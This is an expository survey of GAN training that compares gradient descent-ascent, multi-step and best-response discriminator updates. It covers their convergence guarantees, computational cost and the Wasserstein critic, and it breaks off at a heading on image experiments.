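# Gradient descent-ascent versus best-response discriminator updates in GAN training: convergence, cost and generalisation

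## The minimax problem in GAN training and the update rules compared

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a model that learns to produce new samples, most often images, resembling those in a data set. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample, and the discriminator scores how real a sample looks, whether it is real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to separate real samples from generated ones, and the generator's parameters to make that separation fail. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method.

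Princeton University's *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of lecture notes on deep learning, opens by contrasting GANs with newer generative models such as diffusion models, which optimise a fixed objective. In a GAN, the generator's loss depends on a discriminator that is also changing, so anyone training one has to decide how far to train the discriminator before each generator update. Taking a single gradient step on each network requires the least computation per generator update. The other extreme is to train the discriminator almost to its optimum, its "best response" to the current generator, before the generator is updated. The choice affects whether training converges, how much computation it needs, and how well the generator matches data outside the training set.

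### The objective

Let w stand for the generator's parameters and θ for the discriminator's. Both networks act on one function f(w, θ), which the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises:

min over w, max over θ, of f(w, θ).

In the original GAN, the discriminator's output D_θ(x) is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that x is a real sample. The generator G_w turns noise z into a sample G_w(z), and the objective is

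f(w, θ) = E[log D_θ(x)] + E[log(1 − D_θ(G_w(z)))],

with the first average over real data and the second over noise. For a fixed generator this is the log-likelihood of an ordinary two-class classifier. A perfect discriminator brings it to its ceiling of 0, and a discriminator that answers ½ to everything gets −log 4.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the probability with an unbounded score and dropped the logarithms:

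f(w, θ) = E[D_θ(x)] − E[D_θ(G_w(z))].

An unconstrained discriminator could make this difference arbitrarily large by scaling up its scores. The Wasserstein version therefore requires D_θ to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two samples may differ by no more than the distance between the samples. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced this constraint only roughly, by clipping every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update, and called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce it.

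In practice, the generator maximises log D_θ(G_w(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D_θ(G_w(z))). Goodfellow and colleagues suggested this change because the discriminator rejects poor samples with high confidence early in training, which makes the original term nearly flat. The two networks then no longer share one objective, although most of the convergence and generalisation theory assumes that they do.

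### The primal function

For a given generator, the value of the objective against the best possible discriminator is the primal function,

Φ(w) = max over θ of f(w, θ).

Someone who trains a GAN to make images keeps the generator and discards the discriminator. The value of f at the current pair (w, θ) is a poor measure of the generator's quality, since a generator can score well merely because the current discriminator is weak. Φ avoids this problem by using the best discriminator for each generator. If the discriminator can represent any function, Φ under the original loss equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions, which is zero only when the two are identical. Under the Wasserstein loss, Φ is the earth mover's distance, the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. A discriminator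 of limited size detects only some differences, and Φ then measures only those.

The two losses can give primal functions with very different shapes. Arjovsky and colleagues take real data spread evenly along a vertical line segment and a generator that produces the same segment shifted sideways by w. The earth mover's distance is |w|, which falls steadily as the segments approach each other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every w except zero, where it is 0, so its slope gives the generator no direction.

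The order of min and max also matters. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) argue in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that GAN training is a sequential game in which the generator is chosen first, and the discriminator is then chosen with full knowledge of it. If the order is reversed, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, and its best response is to put all its output on the few points with the highest scores. This is an extreme form of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of samples. When f is convex in w and concave in θ, the two orders give the same value under mild conditions, but GANs rarely have that structure.

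The population objective r(w, θ) is an average over the true distribution, but training can use only r_S(w, θ), the average over n samples. Convergence concerns whether an algorithm reaches a good point of the primal function computed from r_S, and generalisation concerns how good the resulting generator is under r.

These two primal functions are known in the generalisation literature as the empirical and population "primal risk". *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2022) states the goal as minimising the population primal risk. The original 2014 GAN paper argued against fully optimising the discriminator in the inner loop because doing so would take too much computation and, on a finite data set, cause overfitting.

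### The update rules

Let η be the generator's step size and τη the discriminator's, so τ is their ratio, and let t count iterations. If the discriminator's parameters θ must stay inside a set Θ, each ascent step ends by moving θ to the nearest point of Θ. The rules below differ in how recent and how well trained the discriminator is when the generator takes its gradient.

| Scheme | One iteration | Discriminator in the generator's gradient |
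|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) | wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇_w f(wₜ, θₜ) and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + τη ∇_θ f(wₜ, θₜ), with τ near 1 | θₜ, whose last step was against the previous generator wₜ₋₁ |
| Alternating GDA | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + τη ∇_θ f(wₜ, θₜ), then wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇_w f(wₜ, θₜ₊₁) | θₜ₊₁, after one step against wₜ |
| Multi-step GDA | k ascent steps on f(wₜ, ·) from θₜ give θₜ₊₁, then wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇_w f(wₜ, θₜ₊₁) | θₜ₊₁, after k steps against wₜ |
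| GDmax | θₜ₊₁ = a maximiser of f(wₜ, ·), then wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇_w f(wₜ, θₜ₊₁) | θₜ₊₁, the best response to wₜ |
| Two-timescale GDA | the GDA formulas with τ much larger than 1 | θₜ, after one long step against wₜ₋₁ |

Goodfellow and colleagues' algorithm uses the multi-step rule. In their experiments they set k = 1 because it required the least computation, so the original GAN was trained with alternating rather than simultaneous GDA. Arjovsky and colleagues used k = 5. Some papers write alternating GDA with the generator moving first, which changes only the starting point and not how the steps interleave.

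Definitions of GDmax vary slightly. Jin and colleagues find a discriminator whose objective value is within a set tolerance of the maximum for the current generator, then take the generator's gradient there, as in the table. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, compute both updates from the same stored generator and discriminator, so the generator's gradient uses the best response to the generator from one step earlier. The two versions are close when the generator steps are small, as long as the best response does not change abruptly.

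*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-timescale rule to GAN training, giving the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates. Jin and colleagues observe that, for small steps, GDA with ratio τ behaves essentially like one generator step followed by τ discriminator steps. The multi-step rule computes k discriminator gradients for each generator step, while the two-timescale rule computes one and takes a larger step along it. The larger step approximates the multiple steps only while the gradient stays roughly constant over it.

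The choice of update rule matters more because a reasonable discriminator doesn't always give the generator a useful direction. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, describe GDmax and multi-step GDA as approximate gradient descent on Φ, with an inner loop that keeps θ near the best response. GDA doesn't guarantee that θₜ is near the best response, and a step that lowers f(w, θₜ) can raise Φ(w).

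### Smoothness, concavity and the discriminators that have it

Convergence theorems for these rules rest on two constants. A function f is ℓ-smooth if its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance between any two points. It is μ-strongly concave in θ if, for every w, it bends below each of its tangents at least as fast as a parabola of curvature μ:

f(w, θ′) ≤ f(w, θ) + ∇_θ f(w, θ)·(θ′ − θ) − (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

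Setting μ = 0 gives plain concavity. A problem that is nonconvex in w is called nonconvex-concave when f is concave in θ, and nonconvex-strongly-concave when μ is positive. The condition number is κ = ℓ/μ.

In *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025) state in one lemma that, under strong concavity, each generator w has exactly one best response θ*(w), which moves at most κ times as far as w does, and that Φ is differentiable with gradient ∇_w f(w, θ*(w)). GDmax is then ordinary gradient descent on Φ. A large κ is a problem for any single-step scheme, because a small change in the generator can move the discriminator's target a long way. With plain concavity, a generator may have many best responses and Φ can have corners, but Φ remains ℓ-weakly convex, meaning that adding (ℓ/2)‖w‖² makes it convex.

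A neural-network discriminator is not concave in its parameters. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so the original and swapped parameters perform equally well. If the discriminator were concave, the average of the two parameter vectors would perform at least as well, but averaging makes the two units identical, so the network in effect loses one of them. Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore treat their image-generating GANs as nonconvex-nonconcave. Theorists still assume concavity because the general problem is intractable in the worst case without it. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Daskalakis and others that even deciding whether an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard.

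The objective f is concave in the discriminator's parameters θ when the discriminator is linear in fixed features. Suppose its score is θ·φ(x), where training does not change the function φ. Under the original loss, with a sigmoid converting the score to a probability, the discriminator is a logistic regression, whose log-likelihood is concave in θ. Under the Wasserstein loss, f is linear in θ, so it is concave but has no curvature. A discriminator quadratic in x is also covered, because φ(x) can include products of the coordinates of x. Subtracting a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² makes any of these objectives μ-strongly concave. Farnia and Ozdaglar use a test problem of this kind, which has a linear term and quadratic penalties, with μ = 0.1.

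A concave discriminator can miss large differences between real and generated data. The lecture notes *From GAN training to Optimization of Differentiable Games* (Perreault-Lafleur, Tremblay and Milot, 2021) work out the Wasserstein loss for one-dimensional data, with a discriminator θx and a generator w₁z + w₂, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The objective reduces to θ(E[x] − w₂), which doesn't depend on the spread w₁, so a generator with the right mean is optimal however wrong its variance is. Theorems for concave discriminators therefore cover a much weaker adversary than the networks people train, and extending them to those networks requires further argument.

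### One function that shows the difficulty

The same one-dimensional setting gives the standard example. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, call it the Dirac-GAN: all the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its output at the point w, and the discriminator is θx. With the Wasserstein loss and a Lipschitz limit of 1 the problem becomes, up to the sign of θ,

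f(w, θ) = wθ, with θ between −1 and 1.

The best response is θ = 1 for positive w and θ = −1 for negative w, so Φ(w) = |w|. This equals the earth mover's distance between the two points, and the generator should move to w = 0.

#### What counts as nearly solved

Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex Φ is intractable in general, so theorems guarantee only an ε-stationary point. When Φ is differentiable, this is a generator at which the gradient of Φ has norm at most ε. This definition is unsuitable for |w|, because the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at w = 0. The point w = 0.000001 therefore fails the test for every ε below 1, just as w = 50 does.

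The remedy is to measure the slope of a smoothed copy of Φ, the Moreau envelope:

Φ_λ(w) = min over v of Φ(v) + (1/(2λ))‖v − w‖².

The envelope at w is the minimum over v of Φ(v) plus a penalty for the distance between v and w. Lin and colleagues set λ = 1/(2ℓ). Here ℓ = 1, so λ = ½, and the envelope of |w| is w² when |w| is at most ½ and |w| − ¼ beyond that. Its slope near the corner is 2w, so for ε below 1 a generator is ε-stationary exactly when |w| ≤ ε/2. The measure now improves gradually as w approaches the solution. In general, an ε-stationary generator in this sense lies within ε/(2ℓ) of a point where Φ itself has a subgradient of size at most ε. A subgradient is the slope or, at a corner, any value between the slopes on either side.

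#### How the update rules behave on it

Under equal-step GDA the updates are wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηθₜ and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηwₜ. The step is always at right angles to the line from the origin to (w, θ). With infinitely small steps the pair would travel round a circle for ever, as Mescheder and colleagues prove. A finite step along the tangent lands slightly outside the circle, and multiplying out the squares gives

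wₜ₊₁² + θₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(wₜ² + θₜ²).

With η = 0.1 and a starting point of w = 0.25, θ = 0, the generator reaches the data after about 16 steps. By then θ has grown to 0.27, its largest value so far, and pushes w past the target. θ changes sign only after another quarter-turn. After about 280 steps, more than four full turns, (w, θ) is at distance 1 from the origin. The limit on θ then stops the growth, and the pair keeps circling the solution without converging to it. Alternating GDA avoids the outward drift for moderate step sizes, but it also follows a stable cycle.

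From the same start, GDmax sets θ = 1, and w falls from 0.25 to 0.15, 0.05 and then −0.05. The best response flips from 1 to −1, and w alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 from then on. GDmax therefore gets within one step length of the solution and stays there, and a shrinking step size would make w converge. The discriminator, however, never settles, because its best response jumps across the whole permitted range whenever w changes sign, however small the move. This problem has no finite κ, and a discriminator taking short steps cannot follow such a jump.

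The effect of a larger τ here depends on whether θ is bounded. Perreault-Lafleur and colleagues show that, without a bound, simultaneous GDA on wθ diverges for any pair of step sizes, and Mescheder and colleagues found that two-timescale updates did not help the Dirac-GAN reach its equilibrium. With θ confined to [−1, 1], the orbit becomes a narrow ellipse. For small steps, θ still swings from −1 to 1, but w strays only about 1/√τ from zero, so a ratio somewhat above 4/ε² keeps the generator ε-stationary throughout the orbit. Lin and colleagues cite this bounded problem as one that meets their assumptions. They also note that their guarantee covers only the generator, and that θ may keep changing substantially when w is already close to stationary.

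Another option is to penalise the discriminator by subtracting (μ/2)θ² from wθ. The best response then becomes w/μ, cut off at −1 and 1, so it varies continuously with w instead of jumping. The new primal function is the Moreau envelope of |w| with λ = μ. For μ below 2, equal-step GDA now spirals inward near the solution if η is smaller than μ. The R1 penalty used in GAN training is of this kind. It penalises the squared slope of the discriminator's score at real samples. For the discriminator θx that slope is θ, which gives the quadratic penalty above.

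Mescheder and colleagues proved that R1 gives local convergence for more general GANs, and Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, extended the result to a loss that scores each generated sample relative to a real one. Both results guarantee convergence only when training starts close enough to an equilibrium, which is a serious restriction. In Huang and colleagues' test on images of stacked handwritten digits, training with R1 alone diverged early and became stable only when they also penalised the discriminator's slope at generated samples.

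## The case for training the discriminator to near-optimality at every step

The argument for best-response updates is that they turn a game between two networks into the ordinary minimisation of one function, Φ. Supporters therefore have to show that Φ is worth minimising and that gradient descent on it doesn't take too much computation.

### What an optimal discriminator gives the generator to minimise

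For the original loss, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out Φ exactly. Let p(x) be the density of the real data and q(x) the density of the generator's output. For a fixed generator the objective is

∫ [p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx.

Suppose D may be any function with values between 0 and 1. Its value at one point then places no restriction on its value at another, so one can maximise the integrand separately at each x. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and the solution is

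D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The optimal discriminator, D*, outputs ¾ where real samples are three times as dense as generated ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, identifies D* as the Bayes classifier for telling the two distributions apart, which no other rule can outperform.

Now let m = (p + q)/2 be the average of the two densities, so that D* = p/(2m) and 1 − D* = q/(2m). Putting these into the objective gives

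Φ = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m).

Here KL(p‖m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. It is never negative and is zero only if p and m are equal. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is half the sum of the two KL terms, which gives the formula from the previous section.

Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof relies on the same optimum. For any fixed discriminator, the objective is linear in the density q, so its maximum over discriminators, Φ, is convex in q and has no local minimum apart from the global one. The gradient of the objective with respect to q at D* is a subgradient of Φ. If the discriminator reaches D* before every update to q, and each update takes a small enough step against this subgradient, q converges to p.

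This proof assumes that the discriminator can represent any function and that each update changes the density q directly, whereas training updates the weights w. Φ need not be convex in the weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that a neural network introduces multiple critical points. Their algorithm also takes only k discriminator steps per generator step. They expected this to keep the discriminator near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly. They warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator maps many noise inputs to the same output. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) reports that many later algorithms likewise try to learn D*, on the view that GAN training is a finite-sample version of minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

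### Why GDmax is gradient descent on Φ

Since Φ contains a maximisation, its gradient might seem to require the derivative of the best response with respect to w. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about maxima of families of functions, shows that it doesn't. Fix a generator w and its best response θ*(w), and compare Φ with the function f(·, θ*(w)), in which the generator varies while the discriminator stays put. For every other generator w′,

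Φ(w′) ≥ f(w′, θ*(w)),

because Φ(w′) uses the best discriminator against w′. At w′ = w the two sides are equal. The graph of Φ therefore touches the graph of f(·, θ*(w)) at w and never goes below it. If both functions are differentiable, they must have the same slope there:

∇Φ(w) = ∇_w f(w, θ*(w)).

The theorem also guarantees that Φ is differentiable when Θ is bounded and the best response is unique, as it is under strong concavity. In practice, one trains the discriminator, freezes it, and backpropagates through it to the generator as usual.

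The generator's safe step size depends on how fast ∇Φ changes. As w moves, ∇Φ changes directly, at a rate of at most ℓ, and also through the best response, which moves up to κ times as far as w. Lin and colleagues combine the two effects and find that Φ is (ℓ + κℓ)-smooth, and so at worst 2κℓ-smooth. The penalised Dirac-GAN from the previous section, f(w, θ) = wθ − (μ/2)θ², comes close to the first bound. With μ = 0.1, κ is about 10.5 and that bound on the curvature of Φ is about 12.1. Near the solution, Φ(w) = 5w², which has a curvature of 10, although f has no curvature in w.

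### How accurate the discriminator has to be

Gradient ascent generally approaches θ*(w) without reaching it exactly. Let eₜ be the difference between the gradient that the generator uses at iteration t and ∇Φ(wₜ). Because f is ℓ-smooth, ‖eₜ‖ is at most ℓ times the distance from the current discriminator to the best response. Lin and colleagues set the generator's step size to η = 1/(8κℓ), expand Φ to second order and obtain

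Φ(wₜ₊₁) ≤ Φ(wₜ) − (η/4)‖∇Φ(wₜ)‖² + (3η/4)‖eₜ‖².

A step therefore always lowers Φ if ‖eₜ‖ is below about 0.58 times ‖∇Φ(wₜ)‖. A rough discriminator is good enough far from a stationary point, but the required accuracy rises as the gradient shrinks. In the penalised Dirac-GAN at w = 0.05, the best response θ and the slope of Φ are both 0.5. A discriminator at θ = 0 gives the generator no gradient. From there, gradient ascent with step size 1/ℓ closes about 9.5% of the remaining gap at each step, so it reaches the accuracy that guarantees a decrease in Φ after 6 steps and comes within 0.01 of the best response after 40.

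Adding up the inequality over T iterations bounds the average squared gradient:

average of ‖∇Φ(wₜ)‖² ≤ 32κℓΔ/T + 3 max ‖eₜ‖²,

where Δ = Φ(w₀) − min Φ is the distance that Φ can fall. To bring the average down to ε², Lin and colleagues allow each term on the right half of that amount. The first term then requires T = 64κℓΔ/ε² generator steps, which is of order κ/ε². The second requires ‖eₜ‖² to be at most ε²/6 throughout. The result is a guarantee about the average, so some generator along the way is ε-stationary, but the last one may not be.

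Under strong concavity, each ascent step of size 1/ℓ multiplies the squared distance to the best response by at most 1 − 1/κ. If the inner loop starts at a distance of at most R, the diameter of Θ, about κ log(6ℓ²R²/ε²) steps are enough. With κ = 10, ℓ = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 110 ascent steps per generator step. Tightening ε to 0.001 raises that number only to 156, while the number of generator steps grows a hundredfold. The total number of gradient evaluations is of order (κ²/ε²) log(1/ε). Nesterov's accelerated ascent, which adds a momentum term, shortens the inner loop to order √κ log(1/ε) steps and lowers the total to order (κ^1.5/ε²) log(1/ε). For a badly conditioned problem with κ = 10,000, this reduces the total by roughly a factor of 100.

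The logarithm arises because each inner loop in the calculation can start anywhere in Θ. In GAN training, the loop would start from the previous discriminator, which is already close to the last best response. A generator step of size 1/(8κℓ) then moves the best response by at most 1/(8ℓ) times the norm of the gradient used in that step. The discriminator error that still guarantees progress is also proportional to the gradient norm, so once the discriminator has caught up, roughly 2κ ascent steps after each generator step keep it accurate enough. This quantifies Goodfellow and colleagues' expectation about k steps, since k has to grow in proportion to κ. Lin and colleagues point out that the number of inner steps is hard to fix in advance in practice, and for a real discriminator κ is unknown.

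### Discriminators without strong concavity

With plain concavity κ is infinite, so this count no longer applies. Two nearly optimal discriminators can give quite different gradients, as θ = 1 and θ = −1 do in the Dirac-GAN when w is close to zero. Jin and colleagues proved that GDmax still converges, provided the inner loop brings the objective to within some tolerance ζ of its maximum. The proof compares w with a nearby point ŵ, the minimiser in the Moreau envelope of Φ. By the definition of the envelope, Φ(ŵ) is lower than Φ(w) by at least ℓ‖w − ŵ‖². The current discriminator θ satisfies f(w, θ) ≥ Φ(w) − ζ, and f(ŵ, θ) can't exceed Φ(ŵ), so moving from w to ŵ with θ fixed lowers f by at least ℓ‖w − ŵ‖² − ζ. Because f is smooth, the generator's step therefore points towards ŵ unless w is already so close to ŵ that ζ outweighs the squared-distance term.

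The bound on the expected squared gradient of the envelope has one term that shrinks as 1/√T and another, 4ℓζ, that does not depend on T. Reducing the bound to ε² takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ generator steps and a tolerance ζ of order ε²/ℓ. If the discriminator's objective is concave, plain gradient ascent needs on the order of 1/ζ steps, hence 1/ε², for each generator step, so the total is of order 1/ε⁶. The 1/√T rate is slow because Φ has corners, and a generator with a fixed step size bounces back and forth around them.

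Jin and colleagues' theorem assumes that f is smooth and Lipschitz and that the inner loop finds a near-global maximum. It doesn't require f to be concave in θ, so its guarantee for the generator extends to neural-network discriminators. When f is concave in θ, an efficient procedure can provably find such a maximum, but we lack one for neural-network discriminators.

More elaborate nested loops do considerably better in the concave case. In *Efficient Algorithms for Smooth Minimax Optimization*, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019) replace the generator's gradient step with a proximal step, which approximately minimises Φ(v) + ℓ‖v − wₜ‖² over v. The added quadratic outweighs the nonconvexity of f, so each subproblem is strongly convex in the generator and concave in the discriminator. They solve it with a combination of Nesterov's acceleration and Mirror-Prox, a method for convex-concave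 games, and the error falls roughly as 1/k² after k steps. Until the generator is ε-stationary, an exact proximal step lowers Φ by at least ε²/(4ℓ), so order 1/ε² proximal steps are enough. Solving each subproblem to an accuracy of order ε² takes about 1/ε inner steps, so the total is about 1/ε³ inner steps.

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Minimax Optimization* (2020) and several other papers reached the same rate, and in 2025 Lin and colleagues still listed it as the best known. These results support nested loops in general more than they support GDmax, because the inner loop adjusts both networks rather than training the discriminator against a frozen generator.

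Nouiehed and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, drop concavity and assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition instead. For some μ > 0, every generator and every discriminator must satisfy

½‖∇_θ f(w, θ)‖² ≥ μ(Φ(w) − f(w, θ)).

Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the objective must be steeper the further the discriminator's value lies below the maximum. A discriminator with zero gradient is therefore globally optimal, and each step of gradient ascent shrinks the gap to at most 1 − 1/κ of its previous size, where κ is the condition number, as it does under strong concavity. The maximum value Φ also remains differentiable in the generator's parameters, and Danskin's formula gives its gradient at any best response. Sanjabi, Razaviyayn and Lee (2018) showed in *Solving Non-Convex Non-Concave Min-Max Games Under Polyak-Łojasiewicz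 Condition* that multi-step GDA reaches an approximate stationary point in about 1/ε² iterations in this setting, up to logarithmic factors.

Unlike strong concavity, the PL condition allows many optimal discriminators, provided they form a connected set. If two were disconnected, there would be a saddle point between them, where the gradient is zero but the value is below the maximum, and the condition rules out such points. This is a serious restriction for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units turns one optimal set of weights into another, and the condition can hold only if a continuous set of optima connects the two. Nouiehed and colleagues cite imitation learning in a linear control system as a game that satisfies the condition, but that problem is much simpler than generating images.

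They also give a separate method for the concave case, with accelerated ascent in the inner loop. It finds a pair (w, θ) at which both players' gradients are small, using on the order of 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations. This is a weaker target than an ε-stationary point of Φ. Lin and colleagues show that accuracy ε² on the pair guarantees accuracy of order ε on Φ, so reaching that accuracy on Φ takes on the order of 1/ε⁷ evaluations. The table gives the number of gradient evaluations each method needs for an ε-stationary generator, omitting constants and logarithms.

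| Nested-loop method | Source | Strongly concave | Concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDmax with plain inner ascent | Jin and colleagues | κ²/ε² | 1/ε⁶ |
| Multi-step GDA with accelerated ascent | Nouiehed and colleagues | κ⁴/ε² | 1/ε⁷ |
| Nested proximal method | Thekumparampil and colleagues | none listed | 1/ε³ |

GAN training estimates gradients from small batches of data, and averaging out the noise requires more computation, which raises the two figures for GDmax to κ³/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁸.

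### The objection that a perfect discriminator teaches nothing

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, concluded that the procedure this theory recommends for the original loss "doesn't work". The generator's updates get worse as the discriminator gets better. They trained DCGAN, a convolutional GAN for images, for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, then froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy went to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. This happened even with the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose images were already remarkably good. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019), an explanatory article, reproduces their measurements from this set-up, in which the gradient fell by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator iterations.

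A generator that turns 100 noise values into a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values, can reach only a set of at most 100 dimensions in the space of images. Real images probably also lie close to a low-dimensional set. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that, after an arbitrarily small random shift, two such sets either don't intersect or intersect in a set of even lower dimension, as two curves on a sheet of paper cross at isolated points. Almost no samples fall on the intersection, so a discriminator can output 1 in a neighbourhood of almost every real sample and 0 in a neighbourhood of almost every generated one. Because its output is constant around the generated samples, backpropagating through it gives the generator a gradient of zero.

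Their result also covers discriminators that are close to perfect. Suppose the values and slopes of D together differ from those of the perfect discriminator by less than a. The gradient of the original generator loss then has norm below Ma/(1 − a), where M measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. At a = 0.01, the bound is about 0.01M.

This is consistent with Danskin's theorem. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two such distributions is log 2 no matter how close they are, so Φ equals −log 4 + 2 log 2 = 0 and stays there as w changes. GDmax correctly computes the gradient of Φ, which is zero. The convergence theorems do not rule this out, because a generator on a flat part of Φ already counts as ε-stationary.

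A finite training set creates the same problem without any assumption about dimensions. An unrestricted discriminator can output 1 at each of the n training images and 0 everywhere else, which separates them from the output of any generator that almost never reproduces one exactly. The Jensen–Shannon result is therefore informative mainly when the data are infinite and their distribution overlaps with the generator's. *From Approximation to Emergence* also presents the result as an idealisation, because practical training uses minibatch averages and limited networks.

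The alternative generator loss, which trains the generator to maximise log D(G_w(z)), doesn't remove the difficulty. Its gradient contains the slope of D divided by D. Both are close to zero on generated samples when the discriminator is nearly perfect, so a small error in the discriminator can change the ratio greatly. Arjovsky and Bottou found that with this loss the updates still deteriorate as the discriminator improves, and that training becomes "massively unstable".

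### Why the Wasserstein critic can be trained to its optimum

Arjovsky and colleagues answered the objection by changing the loss rather than training the discriminator less. They call their discriminator a critic because it scores samples without classifying them, and the Lipschitz constraint limits its slope to 1. A classifier can separate two nearby sets by jumping from 1 to 0 in the gap between them and staying flat on both sides, which a 1-Lipschitz critic can't do. To maximise the difference between its average scores for real and generated samples, the optimal critic has to rise with slope 1 along the straight line from each generated sample to the real sample it is paired with in the optimal transport plan. Its slope at the generated sample is therefore 1, and further training brings the critic closer to that slope.

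In the previous section's example of shifted line segments, when the generated segment is on the right, an optimal critic scores each point by the negative of its horizontal coordinate. The gradient for w is therefore 1, however far apart the segments are.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a counterpart of Danskin's formula for the earth mover's distance. The distance has gradient −E[∇_w D*(G_w(z))], where D* is an optimal critic, wherever both sides of this equation exist. They also proved that the distance is continuous in w, and differentiable almost everywhere, when the generator is a feedforward network with ordinary noise as input. From this they concluded that one "can (and should) train the critic till optimality", since more critic training makes the gradient more reliable. To check this, they trained an ordinary discriminator and a critic to optimality on two Gaussian distributions.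 The discriminator saturated, while the critic converged to a linear function with usable gradients everywhere.

They also claimed that training the critic to optimality makes mode collapse impossible. A generator collapses when it concentrates its samples where a fixed discriminator scores highest, and a critic retrained to optimality as the generator changes would lower those scores. This would remove this cause of collapse, but it doesn't rule out a local minimum of Φ at which the generator covers only part of the data.

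This reply depends on enforcing the Lipschitz limit, which weight clipping does badly. If the clipping threshold is large, the weights can take a long time to reach their limits, which makes it harder to train the critic to its optimum. If it is small, gradients vanish in networks with many layers, so the original problem returns for a different reason. Gulrajani and colleagues add in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) that clipping excludes some functions that satisfy the Lipschitz limit, so even a fully trained clipped critic may not be the optimal one. They replaced clipping with a penalty that pushes the norm of the critic's gradient with respect to its input towards 1.

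The change of loss also affects how much computation the inner loop needs. With a critic that is linear in its parameters, f has no curvature in θ, so the count based on κ doesn't apply, and GDmax with plain inner ascent has only the guarantee of order 1/ε⁶. Adding a quadratic penalty on the critic's parameters makes κ finite again, but κ stays large if the penalty is weak, and a strong penalty changes the distance that Φ measures.

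## The case for one discriminator step at a time with a larger step size

If the discriminator is close to its best response and the generator takes a small step, the discriminator is still close to its best response afterwards. Supporters of single-step training conclude that the inner loop is unnecessary. They take one discriminator step per iteration, keep the generator's step size much smaller, and let the discriminator catch up over many iterations instead of within one. They still aim to minimise Φ, so they have to show that the discriminator's lag slows the generator's progress only slightly.

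### The two time-scale rule of 2017

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* brought this argument to GANs. Its convergence theorem comes from stochastic approximation, the theory of algorithms that follow noisy gradients, where Borkar proved it in 1997. Both step sizes shrink over time, but the generator's shrinks faster, so τ grows without limit. Eventually the generator is almost frozen on the discriminator's time scale, and the discriminator is almost fully trained on the generator's. The theorem has five conditions:

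- The gradients of both losses are Lipschitz. Networks with smooth activation functions such as ELU can satisfy this, but ReLU networks don't, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero.
- Each network's step sizes have an infinite sum, their squares have a finite sum, and the generator's step size divided by the discriminator's tends to zero.
- The noise from sampling small batches averages to zero and has bounded variance.
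- For each fixed generator w, discriminator training has a locally stable end point λ(w), which varies in a Lipschitz way with w. Generator training against λ(w) has a locally stable end point w*.
- The weights of both networks stay bounded.

Under these conditions (w, θ) converges to (w*, λ(w*)) with probability one, as long as training stays within the regions of attraction of the two end points. The theorem doesn't require a concave discriminator or a shared objective, so it can cover the alternative generator loss that people use in practice. However, the fourth condition assumes much of what one would like to prove. Heusel and colleagues suggest using weight decay to satisfy it, because weight decay adds curvature to both losses. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to work out how many iterations to run or what fixed ratio of step sizes would be large enough.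 For equal step sizes, Heusel and colleagues could cite only results in which the iterates keep returning to a neighbourhood of the solution, possibly a very large one.

The paper overstates its result by calling the limit a local Nash equilibrium, a point near which neither network can lower its own loss by moving alone. When the networks share one objective, the theorem shows convergence only to a stable point of gradient descent on Φ. This is the right target for the sequential game that Jin and colleagues describe, but it need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, if f(w, θ) = −½w² + 2wθ − ½θ², the best response is θ = 2w, so Φ(w) = 1.5w² and two-timescale training converges to w = θ = 0. But with θ held at 0, f = −½w², so the generator could lower its loss by moving in either direction.

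#### The image experiments

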